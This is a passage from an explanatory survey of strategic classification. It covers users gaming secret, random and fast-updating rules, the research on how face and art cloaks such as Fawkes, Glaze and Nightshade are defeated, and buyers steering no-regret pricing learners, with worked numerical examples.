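If secrecy stopped all evasion, it would benefit both the lender and its qualified applicants. The lender could keep its cut-off at 0.6 and make no mistakes, and nobody would spend anything on raising their score. But Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from the resulting decisions, as the Kenyan fraudster did.

People who don't know a rule may also act on a wrong guess. Suppose the lender secretly sets its cut-off at 0.8, expecting qualified applicants to reach it, but the applicants believe it is 0.7. Those who start between 0.5 and 0.7 raise their scores to 0.7, and those between 0.7 and 0.8 see no need to raise theirs. The lender rejects all of them, including the 20% of applicants who are qualified but started below 0.8. If it had published the cut-off, it would have made no errors.

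In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and co-authors call this difference, a robust rule's error when it is secret minus its error when it is public, the price of opacity. They give conditions under which it is positive, so that the platform does better to reveal its rule. In the example it is 20 percentage points. In Kenya it was negative, because the robust rule's error was $0.51 lower when participants did not see the formula. Secrecy seems to reduce error when it leaves people unsure what to do, and to increase it when it leaves them confident but wrong in a way the platform did not foresee.

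The Kenyan result applies to people who had little opportunity to learn. The researchers made sure that nobody faced a secret rule for a target after seeing the formula for that same target. Real borrowers can apply repeatedly and share what they learn.

### Random rules

A platform can also publish a rule that leaves some decisions to chance. Suppose the lender rejects everyone below 0.5 and accepts everyone above 0.7. Between those scores, the probability of acceptance rises steadily, from 25% at 0.55 to 50% at 0.6 and 75% at 0.65. Raising a score by 0.1 increases an applicant's chance of a loan by at most 50 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.5 to the applicant, which equals the cost of raising the score, so nobody gains by raising their score.

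The lender deliberately accepts a quarter of the unqualified applicants with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 and rejects a quarter of the qualified ones between 0.6 and 0.7, for a total error of 5%. If all applicants can change their scores, this rule is less accurate than a cut-off of 0.8, but qualified applicants don't have to evade. If only half can, it is twice as accurate as any cut-off and treats both groups alike. Like the flatter rules that Frankel and Kartik recommend, it works because a small change in score no longer turns certain rejection into certain acceptance.

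The lender faces the same temptation here. Since no applicant has changed their score, the lender can see exactly who is qualified, and it would make fewer mistakes that day by accepting only those above 0.6. If applicants expect this, they will start raising their scores again.

Björkegren and colleagues decided against random rules for another reason. They argue that randomness defeats a major purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how they are being judged. An applicant who scores 0.65 and loses the draw gets an explanation but can't usefully act on it.

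### Objections to the model

*Strategic ML* (Rosenfeld, 2024), a tutorial on the field, describes the standard model as useful, but frustrating because it makes so many assumptions. The model assumes that people know the rule, respond to it perfectly and act independently, that everyone wants the same outcome, and that the platform cares only about accuracy. It also assumes that manipulation costs are fixed, uniform and known to all.

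Whether a platform can learn a good rule depends largely on how the difficulty of gaming varies between people. According to Rosenfeld, when gaming is equally hard for everyone and the rule is a weighted sum of features, a platform needs roughly as much data to learn a good rule as it would if nobody gamed it. If the features that are easiest to change can differ from person to person, learning a good rule can be impossible in the worst case. The experiment in Kenya avoided this extreme by assuming that some people are better at gaming than others but that everyone finds the same behaviours relatively easy or hard to change. Podimata mentions a few methods that work without knowing how hard manipulation is, though only in restricted settings.

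Researchers have made less progress on what people know about a rule. Podimata reports growing interest in people who only partly understand the rule, but no agreement on how to model them. This matters because people can differ as much in how well they understand a rule as in their costs of evading it. Someone whose friends have worked out a lender's formula has an advantage over someone equally capable who has to guess.

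The assumption that everyone wants the same outcome suits loans better than feeds. Nearly every applicant wants to be approved, but one viewer wants more horror films and another wants fewer. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* extends the model to people who want different outcomes. Rosenfeld goes further and considers services such as recommenders, whose users want the system to predict them correctly. These users can change their behaviour in ways that make them easier to tell apart, so a simple rule can sort people it would otherwise have confused. A platform that treated this behaviour as gaming and corrected for it would make its own predictions worse.

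Real-world evidence remains scarce. In 2024, Rosenfeld described the field's experiments as semi-synthetic, meaning they combine real data with simulated reactions, as the Apontador study did. Björkegren and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no other work that had built a robust rule from data and tested it on people who were really trying to manipulate it.

The standard model also has only one round, in which the platform commits to a rule and people react. A platform that keeps changing its rule may in effect be reacting to them. Someone who expects to face the next rule has a reason to consider what the platform will learn from their behaviour, even if that means accepting a worse result now.

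## How update speed and permanent data decide who adapts last

A platform that retrains every few hours reacts faster than people who change their habits once a week. Users can therefore choose their behaviour with its reaction in mind, even though its speed seems to favour the platform. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the slower side becomes the leader, which moves first, and that both sides can do better when users lead. Moving first is much less useful to people who can't change their move later, such as those who post altered photographs that a company then copies.

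### Fast platforms and slow users

Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the two cases with a spam filter. Suppose an email company keeps the same filter for months, while spammers can rewrite their messages every week. The spammers can work out what gets past the filter and send that until the filter changes. The company is then the leader, and Zrnic and colleagues call it proactive. It should choose a filter that will still work once spammers have adapted, just as the lender did by raising its cut-off to 0.8.

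Now suppose the company retrains the filter every couple of hours. A message designed for Monday morning's filter may fail by Monday evening, because the company has since trained a new filter on that message. The spammers now lead and the company reacts, since the clicks spammers get over the week depend mostly on how the filter changes in response to their messages. Spammers therefore do best to choose messages that result in a more lenient filter.

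Spammers don't need to understand how the company trains its filter. The paper assumes only that they are no-regret learners who count the filter's reaction as part of the result of each choice. Spammers who judge each kind of message by a full week of clicks could learn by trial and error which kinds do best once the filter has reacted. Those who look only at the first hour will keep choosing messages that beat the old filter.

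A reactive company only has to keep fitting its filter to the latest messages. A proactive one has to try small variations on its filter, leave each in place until spammers have adapted, and move towards the variations that work best. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on each side's losses and when the two sides' speeds differ enough, average results approach the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. A platform that can measure how quickly its users adapt can therefore choose whether to lead or follow by changing how often it updates.

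### Why both sides can gain when users lead

The paper's simplest example is a linear regression. Suppose a platform predicts a quality that users can't change from a feature that they can. Both have an average of zero and a variance of one, and they match exactly if nobody manipulates the feature. Every user wants a high prediction and can raise their feature by up to 2 units. The platform multiplies the feature by a weight, w, to get its prediction. If everyone raises their feature by m, the results are:

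platform loss = ½ × [(1 − w)² + (w × m)²]

user gain = w × m

The first part of the loss comes from giving too little weight to real differences between users, and the second from inflated predictions. The platform's best response is to give the feature a weight of 1/(1 + m²), which falls as users manipulate the feature more.

If the platform leads, it sets a weight and leaves it there. Users then raise their features by the full 2 units, because doing so raises their prediction whenever the weight is positive. The platform expects this and sets the weight at 0.2. If users lead, they can see that raising the feature by 2 would lower the weight to 0.2, while raising it by 1 would lower it only to 0.5. The smaller change gives them the higher prediction.

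| | Users raise feature by | Platform's weight | User gain | Platform loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Users lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both sides prefer the second row. When the weight is fixed, users gain nothing by holding back. When the platform reacts, holding back keeps the feature informative, so the platform relies on it more. Users also manipulate half as much, which would save them money or effort if manipulation were costly. (In this example, anything up to the limit is free.)

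The two outcomes are the same when users can raise the feature by at most 1 unit. Users who lead never want to raise it by more than that, so under a lower limit they raise it as far as they can, whether they lead or follow. With a limit of 0.5, for instance, the weight is 0.8, users gain 0.4 and the platform loses 0.1 in either case.

This example depends on an unusual restriction. The model has no constant term, so the platform can't subtract the amount that everyone has added. If it could, its loss would be zero in either order, and users would gain nothing on average. The paper's second example is less open to this objection. In it, the platform uses logistic regression to sort people into two classes, and only people in the lower class manipulate their features, so subtracting the same amount from everyone wouldn't undo the manipulation.

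In the second example too, neither side ever does worse when users lead. The researchers simulated it with 10%, 50% and 90% of people in the higher class. With a manipulation limit of 2, both sides did strictly better with users leading at 10% and 50%, but the order made no difference in the long run at 90%. With a limit of 1, the order made no difference at any share. The simulations ran for 50,000 rounds, with 200 updates by the faster side in each, so they don't show that real users would find the better outcome in a reasonable time.

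The model also treats all users as one player, which is a more serious problem. Suppose everyone raises their feature by 1 and the weight is 0.5. A single user who raises theirs by 2 gains 1 instead of 0.5 and has almost no effect on the weight. But if everyone raises theirs by 2, the weight falls to 0.2 and they each gain only 0.4, the same as if the platform had led. A fast platform therefore gives users the chance to lead, but they may have to act together to take it, as ride-hailing drivers do when they log off at the same time to push up fares.

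The platform doesn't always benefit from following, either. In the earlier lending example, a lender that led with a cut-off of 0.8 made no mistakes. Suppose it instead retrains quickly on data about who repays, and nine in ten of the applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.6 raise their scores by 0.1. At each score from 0.6 to 0.7, the lender now finds ten people who repay for every nine who don't. If it only wants to minimise mistakes, it will accept them all, including the 9% of all applicants it should have rejected. This lender would do better to update its rule less often. Zrnic and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, either side may prefer either role.

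### When a user can't take back a move

The spammers move first every week, so they can correct a bad choice the following week, but someone who posts an altered photograph can't change it once a company has a copy. The user's and the company's interests are also directly opposed, as in matching pennies, so the user would do at least as well by moving second.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest over photographs as a dynamic game. Each round has four steps:

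1. The user alters some new pictures, with whatever tool they currently prefer, and posts them.
2. The company copies the pictures and adds them to its collection from earlier rounds.
3. The company trains a model on any part of the collection, by any method it likes.
4. The company tries the model on an unaltered picture of the user, for example from a security camera. The user wins the round if the model fails to recognise them.

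Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the user can't change pictures from earlier rounds. If the company ever finds a method that works on the pictures it already has of someone, it can train on those and ignore everything the person posts afterwards, so a better tool would no longer help that person.

The researchers tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools of a kind often called cloaks, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each test, one celebrity stood in for a user who had altered every picture they posted, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 celebrities. The face-recognition system converted each picture into a list of numbers, then identified a new picture by finding the closest match in the collection.

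A model whose trainer had not prepared for the cloaks misidentified cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected users. The researchers then ran the same tools on other people's pictures and trained the model to treat altered and unaltered pictures of the same person as alike. After that, its error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for the average user.

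Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' detector caught 99.8% of altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered. A company could use a detector like this to discard altered pictures of anyone who also has unaltered ones online. The researchers warn that the police might also take an interest in people for using a cloak.

Adding a secret random element to each user's cloak might prevent this kind of preparation, because a company couldn't use one person's alterations to learn about another's. In 2021 the researchers described designing such a cloak as an open problem, and said it still wouldn't stop a company that was prepared to wait.

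### Why waiting is enough

A cloak exploits weaknesses in the face-recognition models that exist when its designers build it. They hope that other models will share those weaknesses. Models from the same period often do, but later models tend to have different ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed this in a separate test of object recognition. They altered pictures to fool four leading models from 2015, and the alterations also fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

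The same thing happened to the face cloaks. An updated version of Fawkes, released in April 2021, caused a 100% error rate in the model its designers had targeted, but it failed against MagFace, a model other researchers had published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a face-recognition model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, an image model OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey.

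Someone could design a new cloak to defeat CLIP, but a company only needs a model that resists the cloaks on pictures it already has. It can try each new model on those pictures until one works.

Switching to a newer cloak doesn't solve the problem. The researchers simulated users who had altered half of their pictures with the original Fawkes and the other half with the updated version. The model failed every time when all the pictures carried the newer cloak, but only 6% of the time with this mix. The system looks for the closest match, so a new photograph of someone only has to resemble one of their readable pictures. A single unaltered picture online can therefore greatly reduce the protection from cloaking the others. Most people had unaltered pictures online before these tools existed, and a company could use those.

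A company might hesitate to adopt a more robust model if it made more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem with a system that used MagFace first and ran a more robust model only when MagFace was not confident of a match. The system resisted the cloaks and was at least as accurate as MagFace on ordinary pictures. Fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures went through both models.

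The experiments used correctly labelled pictures, with one person evading at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice. But a test counted as a failure unless the system's first guess was right, whereas the police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates that included the right person.

A cloak that works for a year may still be valuable to someone who needs to stay hidden only that long. But users usually can't test the company's model, so they don't know whether their cloak is working or when it stops.

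### Cloaks for artists

Artists have tried similar tools against image generators. Someone can use a few of an artist's pictures to adapt a generator to imitate their style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that makes barely visible changes to a picture to interfere with this. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presented a more aggressive tool that can damage a model trained on altered pictures. In an example from Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, the model mistakes an artist's drawing of a cow for a handbag.

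In an interview for The Markup's *Meet Nightshade* (2023), Shawn Shan, who also led the work on Fawkes, said Nightshade is meant to give companies a reason to work with artists instead of taking their pictures. He confirmed that it can't affect pictures a company has already collected and used for training. As a deterrent, Nightshade doesn't have to work forever. It doesn't have to go undetected either, because a company that spotted the altered pictures and threw them away would be doing what the artists wanted. But it won't deter a company that can easily clean the pictures and use them anyway.

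Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, and found that they gave weak protection. The researchers used simple, widely available methods to weaken the cloaks on work by ten artists, then trained a generator on the results. People compared its imitations with those from a generator trained on unprotected work. If the cloaks had no remaining effect, people would prefer each set about half the time. With the most effective method, the median artist's imitations from cloaked work won at least about 40% of the comparisons, whichever tool was used.

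Even when the researchers didn't try to weaken Glaze, imitations from cloaked work won 30% of the time. By their calculation, Glaze's original evaluation implied 10% at most. They attribute the difference to small changes in how they trained the generator, which an artist can't control. Protection also varied widely between artists, who can't check how much they are getting. The judges were paid online workers because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part.

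The Glaze team replied that the best of these methods significantly weakened the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0. But they found that it often damaged the picture too, especially faces and heavily textured art. They released version 2.1 to resist it better. They also rejected what they took to be the paper's main message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. They argued that virus scanners and spam filters are useful even though nobody can guarantee they will stop future attacks, and that artists are willing to update their tools and treat their pictures again.

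The comparison with virus scanners works for pictures an artist has not yet posted, but is weaker for old ones. Updating a scanner protects the computer it runs on, while treating a picture again does nothing to the copies other people have. Hönig and colleagues add that old pictures with little or no protection make it much easier to imitate an artist who has since adopted a better tool. Glaze is therefore likely to be most useful to artists who are developing a new style or have little work online. It could harm artists who post work they would otherwise have kept offline. Glaze's website says the tool is not a permanent solution, citing the work on face cloaks.

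*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that detected 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade, with no false alarms. It could also remove the alterations, and it worked against Glaze and other cloaks. That weakens Nightshade as a deterrent, because a company with such a system could use the pictures instead of discarding them. Using Nightshade and Glaze on the same picture doesn't seem to help. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that combining them made the alterations easier to detect.

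According to the LightShed team, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times. The researchers told the cloaks' makers about the weaknesses and made their own software available only for research. They told Fast Company Middle East that a cloak would need to be far more random to resist a system like theirs, but that much randomness might make the picture unrecognisable to people. Foerster said the team had considered how to build a much stronger cloak but couldn't guarantee that nobody would break it in another way.

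By 2026, people could remove a cloak without a specialised system. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose image models on six other protection schemes, including Mist. One scheme, designed to stop people from manipulating photographs of faces, had blocked every attempt on the test pictures. After an older image model processed the pictures, 63% of the manipulated faces matched the original person. With a newer model, 78% did.

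The researchers trained a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist and used an automatic classifier to identify the style of the generated pictures. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three guesses for 1.3% of the pictures. This rose to 48.2% when a purpose-built system had first removed the protection, and to 74.6% when a general-purpose model had. Van Gogh was rarely the first guess in any of these cases. One watermarking scheme resisted the general-purpose models much better, but it had a different, easily exploited weakness.

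These image models became better at defeating cloaks as they became better at handling images in general, although nobody had designed them to defeat cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had predicted the same for face recognition. Pleimling and colleagues also designed cloaks with a particular image model in mind, and that model could still remove them.

### Behaviour that can change at the moment of decision

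Someone using a video feed is in a similar position to someone disguising their face from a camera. The user can't change what they watched last month, but they can see how the feed responded to the last video before deciding whether to skip the next one.

Old data also loses its value at different rates. A company can ignore someone's new photographs because the old ones still show what they look like, but a video platform that ignored a user's recent behaviour would miss any change in their tastes. A user whose tastes are changing can therefore make an old record less useful without deleting it. Someone whose face is on file has to wait for the photographs to become outdated.

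Adapting last is most useful to people who can see whether it worked. A traveller at an automatic passport gate knows at once whether it has recognised them, but someone who walks past a security camera in disguise may never find out. Their advantage may also be temporary, because an operator that keeps the recording can run a better model on it years later. The recorded disguise, like an altered photograph that has already been collected, can't be updated to fool the new model.

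## Whether a patient user can teach the system over repeated play

Someone who deals with the same system many times can accept a worse result now to get better ones later. Prices make this trade-off easy to measure. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) asked how a seller should set prices for a buyer who keeps coming back. Their motivating case was ad exchanges, which auction space on a web page each time someone opens it. Often only one advertiser bids, so the seller's income depends on the minimum price it sets. The same advertiser may want thousands of these spaces a day.

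### Teaching a seller to charge less

Suppose a seller sets its prices with a no-regret learner, and each item is worth 10 to the buyer. A naive buyer accepts any price up to 10, so the seller learns to charge almost 10. A strategic buyer could refuse every price above 1. Higher prices would then bring in nothing, so the seller would learn to charge 1, and would do so sooner with a better learner.

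The seller earns only a tenth of what a naive buyer would have paid. It still does well by the usual measure, because no fixed price would have earned much more given the buyer's refusals. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret as the revenue from charging a naive buyer the best fixed price, minus the revenue the seller gets from a buyer who knows its algorithm and plans ahead.

One of their algorithms starts at the highest possible price, cuts it by a fixed percentage after each refusal and keeps it the same after each purchase. Suppose the buyer values each item at 10, the price starts at 10, each cut is 20% and there are 20 rounds. An early refusal lowers the price for more rounds, so the buyer should make all their refusals at the start. After six refusals the price is 2.62, and the buyer gains 7.38 on each of the 14 remaining items, for a total surplus of about 103.3.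 Five refusals would give about 100.8, and seven about 102.7. With six refusals, the seller collects 37 instead of 200, so its strategic regret is 163.

A less patient buyer refuses fewer times. With a discount factor of 0.5, a gain next round is worth half as much as the same gain now, so the buyer refuses once and then pays 8. The table also shows the buyer's horizon, which is the sum of the weights they give all the rounds.

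| Discount factor | Buyer's horizon | Refusals | Price after that | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 20 | 6 | 2.62 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 4 | 4.10 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 8.00 | 152 |

The seller can protect itself against impatient buyers by making smaller price cuts. Amin and colleagues suggest a cut that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, from about 18% for 20 rounds to about 1% for 10,000. With cuts of 1%, the buyer with a discount factor of 0.5 still refuses once, but then pays 9.90. But a buyer who doesn't discount would refuse more than 450 times over 10,000 rounds and then pay about 0.10.

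No other pricing algorithm solves this problem. Amin and colleagues prove that, if values and prices run from 0 to 1, for every algorithm there is some buyer against whom its strategic regret is at least a twelfth of the buyer's horizon. When the buyer doesn't discount future rounds, the horizon is the number of rounds, so the seller's loss grows in proportion to that number.

The proof turns the repeated sale into a single sale:

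1. Take any pricing algorithm and work out how a buyer with each possible value would best respond to it over the whole run.
2. Now imagine a single sale in which the buyer states a value. The seller picks a round at random from the run that a buyer with that value would have produced, and copies its price and outcome. (If buyers discount, earlier rounds are more likely to come up.)
3. Nobody gains by stating a false value, because each run already reflects the best plan for a buyer with that value.
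4. In any such single sale, the seller loses at least a twelfth for some buyer. The repeated sale must therefore lose at least that much per round on average.

So a seller facing a perfectly patient buyer does no better than one who faces a new buyer every time. The seller could still quickly learn what the buyer is willing to pay by choosing prices at random and ignoring the answers, since the buyer would then have no reason to lie. But the buyer would answer honestly only because the seller wouldn't use the answers.

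Real advertisers are often impatient, because an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after its release, and one for a product someone has just looked at loses value quickly. For impatient buyers whose values vary, Amin and colleagues propose an algorithm that tries each price for a while, then charges whichever earned the most. The trials last longer than accuracy alone requires, so that a buyer who keeps lying has to give up more good purchases.

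### How much a user can gain from a learner

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies the same question for games in general, and *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews later findings. The answer depends on whether the platform's algorithm keeps only its ordinary regret low or its swap regret too. Ordinary regret is how much more the platform would have earned by always taking the single action that was best in hindsight. Swap regret is how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another, for example by showing a comedy every time it showed a horror film and leaving its other choices alone.

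Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a user can secure almost their leader value against any no-regret learner. The user only has to behave as a leader would in every round, without announcing a plan or persuading anyone that it is real. In the earlier game with broad and narrow feeds, a user who clicked freely 49% of the time averaged 2.49 from the narrow feed. Against this user, the platform earns an average of 0.49 per round from the broad feed and 0.51 from the narrow one, so a no-regret learner can show the broad feed in only a vanishing share of rounds.

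Teaching the system may take a long time. Hartline gives a guarantee for exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm that chooses an action more often the better it has done. In this game, the guarantee limits the broad feed to a tenth of the rounds only after about 700,000 rounds. If the user clicks freely 40% of the time instead, the platform loses ten times as much from choosing the wrong feed, and about 7,000 rounds are enough. The user then averages 2.4 once the platform has learned, so they give up little by clicking at this rate.

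A user can sometimes get more than their leader value. The next table adapts an example from Deng and colleagues. The user's payoff is listed first, and the labels are illustrative.

| | Feed A | Feed B | Feed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit 1 | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Habit 2 | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The user wants to combine Habit 2 with Feed C, but a platform that predicts Habit 2 will show Feed B. Feed C becomes a best response only if the user spends at least half their time on Habit 1, which cancels out the gain, so their leader value is 0.

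Now suppose the platform always shows the feed that would have earned it the most over all past rounds. The user follows Habit 1 for 500 rounds and Habit 2 for the next 500. After the first half, Feed A would have earned 50 in total, Feed B −500 and Feed C 0. Habit 2 wipes out Feed A's lead in 50 rounds. Feed C then leads for the last 450, because Feed B is still making up its earlier losses. The user earns 2 in each of those rounds, or 900 altogether.

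Hartline explains that this works against mean-based learners, a broad class of algorithms that includes exponential weights. They nearly always choose the action with the best total record, so they still react to old data after the user's behavior has changed. A user who knows this can deliberately build up a misleading record.

The platform in the example has no ordinary regret, because it earned 0 overall and no single feed would have earned more. But it would have gained 450 by showing Feed B every time it showed Feed C, so its swap regret is large. A no-swap-regret learner would switch from Feed C to Feed B long before the end, because its results in the rounds where it used Feed C would be poor.

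Deng and colleagues prove that such a learner never gives the user noticeably more than the leader value. Across the rounds in which the platform showed a particular feed, that feed must be close to a best response to the user's average behaviour, or the platform would have gained by swapping it for another. No mixture of behaviour earns the user more than the leader value against a best response, so the user can't do noticeably better than that with any feed shown in a substantial share of the rounds.

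Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to cap the user's gain from planning when the two sides' interests are directly opposed, or when the platform has only two actions. For example, in the game with only a broad and a narrow feed, the user cannot average more than 2.5 in the long run, even by planning ahead.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that low swap regret is also necessary. If a learner's total swap regret can reach R, then in some game a user can get at least R/2 more than their leader value over the whole run. The paper also shows that low swap regret may not be enough when the platform has private information, such as what advertisers are paying that day. Users can still sometimes manipulate a platform that runs a separate no-swap-regret learner for each possibility.

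In the pricing example, lower swap regret does little to protect the seller, because it only caps the buyer's gains at their leader value. That value is almost 10, since a buyer who accepts only very low prices can get nearly the whole value of every item.

The same methods work against people who learn by trial and error, or who leave their decisions to software that learns this way. Hartline describes a 2018 result by Mark Braverman and co-authors showing that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can extract the full value of what it sells, which is more than it could get from a buyer who responded strategically.

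### What makes teaching difficult

A user who wants to lead has to know how the platform will respond, which usually means knowing what it gains from each outcome. The 49% mixture works only because the user knows that the narrow feed becomes more profitable when they keep to one genre more than half the time. They could learn this by experimenting, but the platform may try to stop them. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner that varies its responses to hide its payoffs while keeping its regret within a set limit. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies players who don't know the learner's payoffs but receive advice about its algorithm.

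The guarantee also fails when a user faces several learners at once. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example that can be pictured as two apps choosing between horror and comedy. Each app gets 1 if they choose the same genre and 0 otherwise, while the user gets 1 only if both choose comedy. If both apps start with horror, neither has a reason to change, so the user always gets 0. In another example, every equilibrium between the learners would give the user 0, but the learners cycle through three combinations of actions and the user averages −1/3. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for several learners, which allows for their choices becoming correlated.

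Even a user who knows everything about the platform may be unable to work out the best plan. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) studied a player planning against a learning algorithm called exponential weights (or multiplicative weights). They proved that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, every efficient planning method falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round in some games. They showed that an efficient method that came close in every game would also solve a hard version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

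In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extended this result in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* to every deterministic mean-based learner that meets a condition on how quickly it adapts. In their games, the planner first has to "activate" an option by building up the learner's record, and can collect the reward later. Some options interfere with each other, and finding the largest set of options that don't interfere is a well-known hard problem. Letting the planner randomise doesn't help, even if it only has to come close to the best non-random plan.

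These results matter less to ordinary users than they might seem to, because they concern the best possible plan in worst-case games with many actions. Assos and colleagues list easier cases, including games with two actions for each side and learners with a small memory. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that planning is easy when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. Finding the leader's strategy is also easy if the user knows both sides' payoffs. The user may still be unable to get the extra gain that comes from exploiting the learner's memory as fully as possible.

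### Waiting before learning

A platform can make misleading behaviour less attractive by waiting before it uses what it has observed. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, work out how long it has to wait. Suppose the user's payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, the discount factor is γ, and the platform ignores each response for D rounds. A false response can then affect only payoffs that are at least D rounds away, and the most these can be worth now is

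γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, a user won't give up more than about 0.05 in immediate reward to mislead the platform, so the platform can treat their behaviour as nearly honest. It still needs a learning method that tolerates small errors, because users may lie when they lose almost nothing by it.

Short delays have no effect. At the same discount factor, a delay of 10 rounds gives a limit of about 3.5, which is more than a user could sacrifice in one round. The limit doesn't fall below 1 until the delay reaches 22 rounds.

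Waiting can also increase the platform's losses. The platform can run D copies of the learning algorithm in turn, so that each copy waits D rounds between turns. But each copy then has to learn everything separately, which can multiply the platform's losses by D. Haghtalab and colleagues find that it is often better to collect responses in batches and update once per batch. In several settings, including pricing, the delay then adds to the usual losses from learning instead of multiplying them.

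Cen and colleagues (2023) doubt that delay would solve the problem in practice. They argue that people think about how a platform uses their data "without much regard for *when* the consequences will arise". Their model therefore assumes that users care about where the feed ends up in the long run and don't discount the future, so users in the model are as willing to mislead a slow platform as a fast one.

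Delay works poorly even against users who do discount, if the rounds are short. If someone watches 100 videos a day and cares 90% as much about tomorrow's feed as about today's, their discount factor from one video to the next is about 0.999. To bring the limit down to 0.05, the platform would have to wait for about 9,400 videos, or three months. A feed that ignored everyone's last three months would serve its naive users badly. Delay looks more promising for advertising exchanges, where buyers lose interest quickly and may value later rounds much less than the current one.

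### Platforms that can change their minds

In all of these models, the platform commits to a learning algorithm and the user plans around it. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, note that a seller may have to do this for contractual reasons, and that patient buyers can exploit it. A seller without such a commitment could let the buyer refuse six times, guess why, and put the price back up to 10, in which case the buyer would have given up six purchases and gained nothing.

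But a seller that is free to change its prices has another problem, because a buyer may gain by refusing a price below what the item is worth to them. Suppose the seller meets the same buyer twice, and the item has the same value to the buyer both times, either 10 or 4 with equal probability. The seller doesn't know which. If the buyer pays 9 in the first round, the seller learns that their value is 10 and charges 10 in the second, so the buyer gains only 1 in total. If refusing would convince the seller that the value was 4, the buyer would pay 4 in the second round and gain 6.

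To make accepting as attractive as that, the seller would have to start at 4 or less. But buyers with a value of 4 would accept that price too, so the seller would learn nothing from a sale. Its best plan is to charge 4 and then 10, which earns 9 on average. If it could commit to charging 10 both times, it would earn 10 on average, since half of the buyers would each pay 20 in total.

People hold back when doing well, or paying a lot, will raise what the other side demands next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, analysed it in long relationships between a buyer and a seller, where each trade reveals a little more about what the buyer would pay. Laffont and Tirole (1988) found it in a model of an authority that updates an agent's incentive scheme after seeing the agent's performance. In their model, no first-period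 scheme can get agents of every ability to reveal how able they are. When the authority is already fairly sure of the agent's ability, its best scheme leaves agents of many different abilities behaving alike.

Committing to use past purchases may not help the seller either. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) considers a seller who can promise prices that depend on what the buyer did before, but can't reward a purchase with a lower price next time. In its model, the seller does best to post all its prices in advance and ignore the buyer's behaviour. This protects the seller from manipulation and leaves buyers with no reason to hide their behaviour.

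### Learning from one user or from a crowd

A buyer can teach the seller only if the seller uses that buyer's behaviour to set the prices that buyer sees later. Amin and colleagues point out that the incentive to lie disappears if each buyer appears once and the price depends only on earlier buyers. Someone who refuses a price of 10 may then help the next customer, but loses an item they wanted at that price.

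Nedelec and colleagues contrast two markets. eBay observes huge numbers of auctions and can plan for the long term, while most of its customers take part in only a few and have little reason to plan ahead. In online advertising, a few large firms bid on behalf of many advertisers and deal with the same seller billions of times a day. These firms have the patience and the volume to influence what the seller learns.

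Someone using a personalised feed has some influence over it, because they return thousands of times, like the advertising firms, and the feed responds to their history. But the feed also relies on patterns from millions of other people, which one user can hardly change. A shopper who appears as a new customer each time avoids building a record that a seller could use against them, but also gives up their influence over later prices.

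## How users shape recommendation feeds and how well it works

There is good evidence that many people try to steer their feeds by liking some items and ignoring others. It is harder to find out whether this works, because a feed changes for many reasons at once and users can't see which of their actions caused which change.

### An experiment with a music player

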